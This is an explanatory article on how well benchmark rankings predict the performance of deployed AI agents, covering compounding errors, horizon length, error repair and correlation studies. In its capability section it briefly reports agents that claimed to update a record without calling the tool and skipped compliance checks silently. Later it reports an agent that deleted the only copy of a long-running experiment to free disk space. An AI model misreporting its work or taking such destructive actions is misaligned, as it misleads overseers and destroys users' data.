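# Benchmark rankings and the capability of deployed AI agents

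## What benchmark rankings measure and what a deployed agent has to do

An AI benchmark is a standard test that researchers run on many models to compare them. Developers of large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with almost every release, and independent firms combine the scores into rankings. Companies use the rankings to choose a model, and analysts use them to estimate how far one country's developers trail another's. For years most benchmarks consisted of exam questions, but people increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks by operating software. Researchers disagree about how well rankings based on exam questions predict performance on those tasks.

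### A question and a task

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, is a typical test of the older kind. In the first problem of its test set, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily takings, which are $18. A scoring program compares the final number in the model's response with the answer key and marks it right or wrong. The model's score is the percentage of problems it gets right.

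A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each answered in one response and scored against a key. Static benchmarks differ in subject and format. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and GPQA consists of hard science questions. In all of them, nothing the model writes affects the input it gets next.

Fixing a website that accepts logins with the password field left empty is an ordinary programming job. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company behind Claude, uses this fault as an invented example. The model first requests the files that handle logins. A program around the model fetches them and adds their contents to the model's input. The model proposes an edit, the program applies it, and the model requests a run of the project's tests. The tests might show that the site now rejects an empty password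 but still accepts a missing one. The model reads the error, changes the code again, reruns the tests and stops once it judges the work complete. The grader then runs its own tests on the code and looks in the security log for a blocked login, rather than relying on the model's closing message that the fault is gone.

An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, sees the results and decides what to do next. The program around the model is the harness, which gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Many people also call this a scaffold, though Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the part that runs the loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into six jobs: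 turning files and screens into something the model can read, choosing what goes into the model's input, running the loop, carrying out the model's actions, storing its progress and checking the results.

An agentic benchmark tests whether an agent can complete multi-step tasks in a software environment. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents receive real bug reports from popular open-source projects. A fix counts only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

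### What the task demands beyond the question

Janet's problem contains everything the model needs, but in the login task the agent has to choose which of perhaps thousands of files to look at and then use its tools correctly. It can make mistakes that checking its answer against a key would not reveal. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, ran agents through long simulated conversations in finance, healthcare and programming. Some agents reported updating a record without calling the tool for it, and some skipped compulsory compliance checks without saying so. Bousetouane's company makes the testing software, which is a reason for caution about the scores, but anyone can check the log for a missing tool call.

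A wrong answer on GSM8K loses one point and doesn't affect the next problem, but an agent that misreads the login code may build on the mistake for an hour, and small error rates compound over many steps. The failed test in the example, however, revealed the mistake while there was still time to fix it, and a static benchmark gives the model no such chance. An agent could therefore be more or less reliable than its model's static score suggests, depending on how well it notices and fixes errors. The agent also has to keep track of the original goal as the record of its actions grows.

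A deployed agent also has to stop at the right time. *DeployBench* (2026) tested whether five leading models could get published research software running on bare machines. The best model completed 51.0% of the 51 tasks and the worst completed 7.8%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the task itself.

Sometimes an agent should ask someone for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took database and programming tasks that leading models could mostly solve and added three to five obstacles to each, in the form of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied a fact only when asked about it. The results below give the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

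| Model | Database: all facts given | Database: agent must ask | Programming: all facts given | Programming: agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

Newer models have since replaced all four, and the weakness may not last. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, it also solved more tasks.

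Developers charge for model use by the token, a word fragment used to measure input and output, and an agent uses tokens at every turn of the loop. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PACE* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $0.006 per question on MMLU and $1.19 per task on SWE-bench Verified, about 200 times as much. At $1.19 per task, a buyer may well prefer a model that solves slightly fewer tasks for a third of the price.

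### Three complaints about rankings, and the reply

Critics of benchmark rankings make three complaints that are easy to run together.

One is compression: the ranking has the models in the right order but makes the distances between them look too small. The database results above have this pattern. With all the facts given, less than five points separate the four models. When the agents have to ask, the spread is 34 points and the order is the same. (Both sets of results come from agents, so they illustrate the pattern without testing static benchmarks. Trinh and colleagues also picked tasks that top models solve about 85% of the time, which narrows the starting spread by design.)

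Another complaint is that the model with the higher score is sometimes the worse one in use. On the programming tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro is well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 until the agents have to ask questions, and then it falls behind. The evidence for that reversal is weak, since Gemini solved roughly 8 tasks and Claude roughly 14. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) doubted the order of developers' own agentic coding results, which put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 above OpenAI's GPT-6 and far above Anthropic's Fable 5.1, mainly because the companies had disclosed so little about the harnesses, prompts and tools they used.

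The most radical complaint about rankings is that they measure the wrong quantity. Users care about deployment capability, which is how much useful work a model, its harness and the available computing power complete together under real conditions. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), an article for programmers, points out that benchmark harnesses are usually minimal, while a company's own agent works with private code, house rules and many extra tools. The article's example, in which a model that scores 92% on SWE-bench does worse on the reader's own work than one that scores 88%, is hypothetical. But even if a ranking ordered models perfectly, a weaker model with a better harness and more computing power might still get more done.

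Compression and misordering cannot both be true of the same pair of models. The complaint that benchmarks measure the wrong quantity is compatible with either, but it needs different evidence, which comes from holding the model fixed and changing everything else.

The opposing view to all three is that one general ability drives most scores, so a model that does well on exam questions will usually do well as an agent too. Two analyses give this view strong statistical support. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best explains the variation among models accounts for about half of it. Both GPQA's hardest questions and SWE-bench Verified count positively towards that sum. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor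 accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. This is to be expected, because an agent fixing the login fault has to read, reason and write code, and static benchmarks test all of those.

Epoch AI also found a weaker second dimension, on which models good at agentic tasks tend to be poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models of the time were at one end of this dimension. The group treats this as slight evidence that scores may rise together because developers work on every skill at once, rather than because the skills share an underlying cause. If so, performance on exam questions and performance on agent work would stay linked only as long as developers kept working on both.

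The general-ability view most weakens the complaint that benchmarks rank models in the wrong order. It weakens the complaint about compression much less, because two sets of scores can put models in the same order but with different gaps between them.

### Percentage points, odds and saturation

Gaps between benchmark scores are hard to interpret partly because the same one-point gain can remove different shares of a model's errors. A model that goes from 98% to 99% halves its errors, from two in every hundred questions to one. A model that goes from 50% to 51% reduces its errors by only 2%, from 50 in every hundred to 49.

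Odds are a better measure here. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, or *p*/(1 − *p*) for a success rate *p*. At 98% they are 49 to 1, and at 99% they are 99 to 1, about double. At 50% they are 1 to 1, and at 51% only 1.04 to 1. A model at 50% has to reach about 67% to double its odds, so by this measure that improvement is about as large as going from 98% to 99%.

The choice of scale can change the verdict on real models. Guo and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3.1 as a case of modest returns: the largest version took over four times as much computing power to train as the next one down, and scored 1.7 points higher on GSM8K. Meta reported scores of 95.1% and 96.8%, so errors fell by about a third, which is a much larger improvement. Converting scores to odds does not remove all compression, however. In the database tasks above, Claude Opus 4.6's odds of success were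 1.6 times those of GPT-5.3-Codex when the agents had all the facts, and nearly 12 times when they had to ask.

Expressing scores as odds is still a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that scores support statements about which model is better but not about how much better. No single scale fits both an autopilot, where the last fraction of a percent may be all that counts, and scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative. Near the top of the range, a few wrong entries in the answer key can outweigh the difference between models. Small differences can also be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, scores of 98% and 99% are less than two standard errors apart if the two results are treated as independent.

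Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models crowd together near the top like this. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the first and fifth models by the gap's standard error. If the result is *R*, the index is exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which put them in the bands the paper calls high or very high. That count is sensitive to how test size is handled. To keep very large tests from dominating, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 10,000 questions counted as 100. When they used the full number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed.

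Developers seem to be moving on from the old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several models have passed 90% on MMLU and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without MMLU scores.

Agentic benchmarks also saturate. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs of eight of them and traced much of the crowding of scores to pass/fail marking. For example, the top ten agents on ALE-Bench have different contest scores but tie when they are compared only with the median human. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on pass or fail differed more than tenfold on the quantity used to decide whether they passed. This is good evidence that pass/fail marking compresses the differences between agents, though a tenfold difference in one measured quantity need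 not make an agent ten times as useful.

### Static or agentic, public or withheld

Whether a benchmark is static or agentic has nothing to do with whether its questions are public. All four combinations exist:

| | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Static | GSM8K, MMLU | GSM1k |
| Agentic | SWE-bench Verified | AutomationBench-AA |

The company Scale AI wrote GSM1k in 2024 as a set of new problems to match GSM8K, and did not publish it at the time. AutomationBench-AA consists of 657 private tasks in simulated business software, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that publishes a widely used ranking.

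Much confusion comes from comparing benchmarks that differ in both respects at once. Suppose a model does well on MMLU and badly on AutomationBench-AA. It may be a poor agent, or its MMLU score may be partly due to contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in its training data. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Comparing benchmarks within one row or one column of the table would work better, because only one respect changes.

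An agentic format doesn't protect a test from leaks either. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) treats the reversal as the most visible case of a wider problem with contamination and faulty answer keys. Keeping a test secret also has limits. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though their sample included only four private ones.

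Current rankings mix types of test. In version 5.0.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis gives 60% of the weight to five tests that set tasks in software environments. It has dropped GPQA, which still had 6% in the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) used in June. The complaint that rankings rest on exam questions therefore applies less to this index than to older ones. The complaint that rankings measure the wrong quantity still largely applies, because on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work tied for the largest weight in the index, every model runs in the firm's own harness, with no internet access and nobody to ask.

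## Theory: how small differences in accuracy grow over many steps

The argument that rankings make real differences between agents look small starts with a simple calculation. Step accuracy, *p*, is the chance that an agent carries out one step of a task correctly. If *p* is the same at every step, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole task, then the chance of completing a two-step task is *p* × *p*, and the chance of completing a task of *t* steps is *p*ᵗ.

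Horizon length is the number of steps a model can complete without error at a stated success rate *s*. Setting *p*ᵗ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *t* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so the horizon is *t* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). The table shows this calculation for three invented models.

| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 99% success |
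|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.6% | 0.7% | 138 steps | 2 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 steps | 10 steps |

The first and last models are 0.9 points apart on a one-step test, which most readers of a ranking would treat as a tie, but 54 points apart over 100 steps. The gap in points shrinks again on very long tasks because both models nearly always fail. The ratio between their horizons stays at about ten to one whatever success rate *s* the user needs, because ln(*s*) cancels out.

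When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon and roughly doubles the odds of success on each step. The odds scale therefore has a practical meaning for chains of this kind, since doubling the odds on each step roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete half the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to reach the optimistic conclusion that models could keep doubling the length of task they complete while their scores on short tests appear to level off. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles that length, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a point.

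The formula supports the complaint that benchmarks compress differences between models, but not the complaint that they misorder models, because a higher *p* always gives a longer horizon. A static benchmark score also can't simply be used as *p*. A GPQA question is much harder than a step such as opening a file, and a model might miss the question because it lacks knowledge but fail the task because it miscopied a file name, so the two error rates need not move together.

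### When agents repair their mistakes

The least realistic assumption is that one mistake ruins the task. In the login example, a failed test exposed the incomplete fix and the agent tried again. If an agent catches and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they do harm, the chance that a step goes wrong and stays wrong is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

Suppose two models both have 99% step accuracy, but one repairs half of its errors and the other repairs nine in ten. Their remaining error rates are 0.5% and 0.1% per step, so their 50% horizons are about 138 and 693 steps. A one-step test with no chance to correct errors would score them equally. A model with only 98% step accuracy that repairs nine in ten errors has a horizon of about 346 steps, which is longer than that of the 99% model that repairs half. These calculations are illustrative, and they matter in practice only if real models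 differ a lot in how well they repair errors.

The measured differences are smaller than those in the invented example. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs and identified 1,403 errors. The agents fixed 725 of them, about 52%, without outside help. On tasks that three of the models shared, the repair rates ranged from 43.8% to 64.4%. If those models had equal step accuracy, the formula would give the model with the highest repair rate a horizon about 1.6 times as long as the one with the lowest, which is a useful advantage but far less than fivefold.

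Whether an agent recovers from a mistake also depends on its environment. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in programming, terminal work and science. After its first mistake, the agent still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. Programming agents often overlooked their errors but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them plenty of feedback. Agents doing other work in a terminal tended to notice their errors but not recover. The choice of harness made little difference to recovery.

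Smaller models may be much worse at repairing their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, repaired about 19% of its wrong steps on two tests of tool use. The figures from these works are not directly comparable, because Duan and colleagues counted an error as repaired once that error was gone, while Rahman and colleagues required the whole task to succeed.

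The simple formula also assumes that an agent fixes an error immediately or never. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead treats a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run may become contaminated, and a contaminated run may recover or fail permanently. With the paper's illustrative per-step chances of 3% for contamination and 5% for failure, half of all runs have failed after about 44 steps if agents never recover. If contaminated runs have a 10% chance of recovering at each step, it takes about 85 steps for half to fail, and with a 50% chance it takes about 268.

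### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models that look equal on a single step differ over many steps. They wanted to test execution alone, so they supplied the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan was a sequence of words from the dictionary, given one per turn. At each turn, the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the result.

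The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones. This is good experimental evidence of compression, because most of these models were almost equally accurate on the first turn but differed clearly after a few dozen.

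The totals went wrong sooner than a constant error rate would predict, because accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. One possible cause was the growing context, the text the model reads before each response. To separate this from other causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. In one version all the answers were right, and in others a chosen share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

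Even when all the earlier answers in the context were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start because of the length. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 handled the length well, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

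Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the record of earlier answers was completely wrong or correct. The set-up may have helped them, because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' new reasoning also did not refer back to their old answers.

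In a final experiment, the researchers gave each model the whole list of words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 80% horizons within a single response, so they aren't comparable with the 50% horizons in the table above. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. On a test of 1,000 such steps, both would probably score 100%.

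All four models are old, and the ratios between them are no guide to current models. The task is also unlike most agent work, because each step has one correct action and correcting an earlier total earns no credit. Adding a list doesn't have to happen in order, although a version that used matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel, gave similar results. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

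### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

Later experiments support the self-conditioning effect but not the idea that reasoning always removes it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two failed solutions and told them to check these before writing their own. On competition mathematics, most of the open-weight models lost about 10 to 20 points, while the strongest models lost much less and sometimes nothing. Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not eliminate the loss.

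A failed solution in the context lowered weaker models' scores more, so the gaps between models widened. On ten problems from a 2024 competition, GPT-5 scored 88.8% and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, scored 51.9% when they started afresh. With one failed solution in the context, GPT-5 scored 88.1% and GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5%, so GPT-5's lead grew from 37 points to 71. Ten problems is a small set, even with 16 attempts at each, but GPT-OSS-20B lost a large part of its score on all the other sets too.

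The two experiments probably produced different results about reasoning because their models used earlier answers differently. Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models could ignore their earlier answers, while Cheng and colleagues instructed their models to examine the failed attempts. An agent on its fourth attempt at the same bug is closer to Cheng and colleagues' setup, since it has to take into account what it has already tried.

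*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers in the context also lowered the performance of the commercial models GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on coding. In smaller models, performance fell further as the same mistake appeared more often.

Evidence from real agent runs is harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong. Self-conditioning may explain some of this, but hard tasks produce clusters of errors even without it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes this objection to observational studies in general, because nobody assigned the errors at random. The experiments with inserted errors avoid this problem, but they use simpler tasks.

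A model may not have a single per-step accuracy to measure. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, process 400 records in a row and scored the parts of each step separately. The model had to number the records, add two figures and flag any record it had seen before. Its error rate in spotting repeats rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Its error rate on work that needed only the current record, such as the addition, stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5%. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps.

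Serval then raised one of the model's own record numbers by ten. In all 20 runs, the model carried on counting from the wrong number. When the software put a reminder of the correct number before each message, the model returned to the right count within two steps, again in all 20 runs. The repair rate therefore depends on both the model and its harness, the software around it, so a ranking of models alone can't show it.

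### Ord's half-life

Steps are hard to count in real work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs for it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation of METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. In this model, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. This is the *p*ᵗ formula with minutes in place of steps. Success falls with task length as a radioactive sample decays, and the agent's half-life is the length of task that it completes half the time.

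This model predicts an agent's success rate at any task length from one number per agent. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The task length an agent can manage at 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the length it can manage at 50%. At 99% success, it should be about a seventieth. METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter instead of the predicted third. Ord considered that close enough given the noise. His curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter.

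The model fit humans less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length. People may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord also pointed out that averaging over people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

The results for AI agents also deviated in a consistent direction. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the 80% lengths at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% lengths. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, in which success at length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ). The parameter λ sets the scale, and κ determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a lower κ gives a falling rate. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1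 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong.

Hamilton's estimates of κ showed no clear trend with model size, which gives some support to trusting rankings. If two models have the same κ, the ratio between their task lengths is the same at every success rate, so whichever is ahead at 50% is also ahead at 99%. Their order could change with the success rate if their κ values differ.

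Ord notes that much useful work needs 99% reliability, but the 99% lengths are very uncertain. With a κ of 0.6, an agent's 99% length is less than a thousandth of its 50% length, rather than a seventieth. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% lengths about 20 times as long.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the falling failure rate may not occur within any single task. If a collection contains easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, agents soon fail the hard ones. Nearly all the successes at longer lengths then come from easy tasks, and the combined curve flattens as though agents became more reliable during a task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that curves of METR's and Hamilton's types can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

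Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate is constant and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a task as in one run of a task twice as long. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results suggested a rising rate, which is what compounding errors would produce.

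That second finding is fragile. In the later release it held for only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way, and for none of the ten when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. It also rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and difficulty for an agent might simply grow faster than human working time. A constant rate is therefore still a reasonable guess within a single task, even though it doesn't describe the overall curve.

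### When gaps widen and when they shrink

Small differences in accuracy matter most in long chains where a mistake is permanent. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, which the outcome check scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted a large directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. No later repair could have restored the files. When mistakes are permanent, *r* is zero for every model, and the horizon depends on *p* alone.

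The system in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores checkpoints of both the agent's context and its working environment, so the agent can return to an earlier state after an error and keep what it has learned. Success rates on long tasks rose across several models and harnesses. If weaker models make more errors, they have more to gain from such a system, though a stronger model might make better use of each retry.

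Gaps also shrink when both models can already do the task. Over ten steps, step accuracies of 99.9% and 99.99% give success rates of 99.0% and 99.9%, a difference that few users would notice. Retries have a similar effect if someone can easily tell a good result from a bad one. If one model completes a task 40% of the time and another 60%, allowing up to five independent attempts raises their success rates to about 92% and 99% and narrows the gap from 20 points to 7. Without a reliable check, the user still has to pick one attempt, and most of that benefit disappears.

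*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that simple checks at each step can keep errors from accumulating over a very long task. Its system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Each call to the model included only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted.

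If the right answer has only one rival, the chance that it wins by a margin of *k* votes is 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ), where *p* is the model's accuracy on a single step. With a margin of three, a model with 99% step accuracy makes about one error per million steps, and a model with 99.9% makes about one per billion. In theory, voting raises the ratio between their horizons from ten to one to a thousand to one. But on a task of 1,000 steps, both succeed about 99.9% of the time or more, compared with 0.004% and 37% without voting. Voting lets both models complete much longer tasks and nearly removes the difference between them on any task of ordinary length.

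The remaining difference is mostly in cost. A less accurate model may need more votes per step, but it can still cost less overall if each vote is cheap enough. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would solve the puzzle for far less than the other commercial models they considered, including o3-mini, which made fewer errors per step.

Voting fails when the copies make the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that majority votes barely helped on their running sums, where every copy read the same history. Meyerson and colleagues kept earlier moves out of the context, and when they ran 10,000 sampled moves twice, no move went wrong both times. Their puzzle also divides into moves, with a known strategy for choosing each one. An agent repairing a login page can't list its steps in advance, because which file it should open next depends on what it found in the last one.

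## Correlation studies: how well static scores predict agent scores

Step accuracies and repair rates are hard to measure in ordinary work. Researchers can instead give the same models both static and agent tests and check whether the models that answer questions well also do well as agents. Most of these studies report a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

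The results of these studies are favorable to benchmarks. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so rankings agree almost as well across categories as within them.

### Predicting agent scores from 100 cheap questions

The most direct test of the link is PACE, a method that Song and colleagues developed to avoid the high cost of agentic benchmarks. They studied 14 leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They collected the models' answers to about 44,000 questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks and their scores on four agentic benchmarks. Three of these involve programming: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include images, and SWT-Bench,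 in which the agent writes tests that expose a bug. The fourth, GAIA, consists of research questions that require web browsing and other tools.

For each agentic benchmark, PACE selects 100 questions. Some are those whose results correlate most strongly with the models' agentic scores. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, so a question that better agents tend to get wrong can also qualify. The others have both a high correlation and high leverage, which measures how much a question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results. A linear regression then predicts a model's agentic score from its results on the 100 questions.

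Song and colleagues tested the method on each of the 14 models in turn. They chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13 models, then predicted the score of the one left out.

| Agentic benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
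| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

Guessing would put half of the pairs in the right order. Predicting equally well by running a random sample of the agentic tasks costs about 100 times as much. Even 25 questions gave an average rank correlation of 0.83.

This is strong evidence for the general-ability view because the 14 models were all close to the best available, where rankings are hardest to predict, and single-response questions still provided most of the information needed to rank them as agents.

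Published static scores may not order agents equally well, because PACE searches a huge pool for the questions that happen to fit. SWE-bench Verified is a text-only test of bug fixing, yet 63 of the 100 questions PACE chose for it came from VisualWebBench and VisualPuzzles, two tests of image understanding. Only seven tested code writing. According to Song and colleagues, most of the models could already answer the coding questions, so those questions no longer separated them.

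Luck may also have played a part, because with 13 models and 44,000 questions, many questions will match the agentic ranking closely by chance. Song and colleagues also tried a standard regression method that chose questions and weights together. It reproduced the SWE-bench Verified ranking perfectly for the models used to fit it, but its rank correlation for the removed models was only 0.15. PACE did far better on the same check. But the check is a little easy, because 11 of the 14 models had a closely related model from the same developer in the set. For instance, when Claude Opus 4.6 was removed, Claude Opus 4.5 remained.

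PACE was weakest on SWE-bench Verified, where it put about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order. Its average error there was small, but predicting the average score for every model would also give a small error if the models score within a few points of each other.

Song and colleagues list several other ways the method could fail. A developer who knew the 100 questions could train on them. A new kind of model might not follow the pattern of the old ones, so the questions need regular replacement. All four agentic benchmarks ran in one harness, OpenHands, so the predictions may not carry over to another.

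### Rankings hold up better than scores

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examines whether part of an agentic benchmark can stand in for the whole. It shows whether agents' rankings or the gaps between their scores are more stable when conditions change. The study includes no static questions, so it can't show whether static scores predict agent scores.

Ndzomga selected tasks using one group of agents, then used those tasks to predict how other agents would score on the full benchmark. The data cover eight agentic benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. The table gives the rank correlation and *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. An *R*² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average score for every agent.

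| Agents whose results Ndzomga predicted | Rank correlation | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, using the same harness as the others | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One agent, using any harness | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Agents using a harness not seen before | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

These figures use whichever way of selecting tasks worked best on each benchmark, so they are somewhat optimistic. The averages over all the selection methods show the same pattern, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 and *R*² of 0.46 to 0.74. With an unfamiliar harness, the best methods still put about 90% of pairs in the right order, but their predicted scores were much less accurate. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, *R*² fell below zero while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

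Rankings stay accurate because many distortions change scores without changing their order. If a new harness adds ten points to every agent's score, or halves every gap, predictions of the scores will be wrong but the predicted order will still be right. This result is therefore evidence against the complaint that benchmarks rank models in the wrong order, but it gives no reason to trust the size of the gaps between them.

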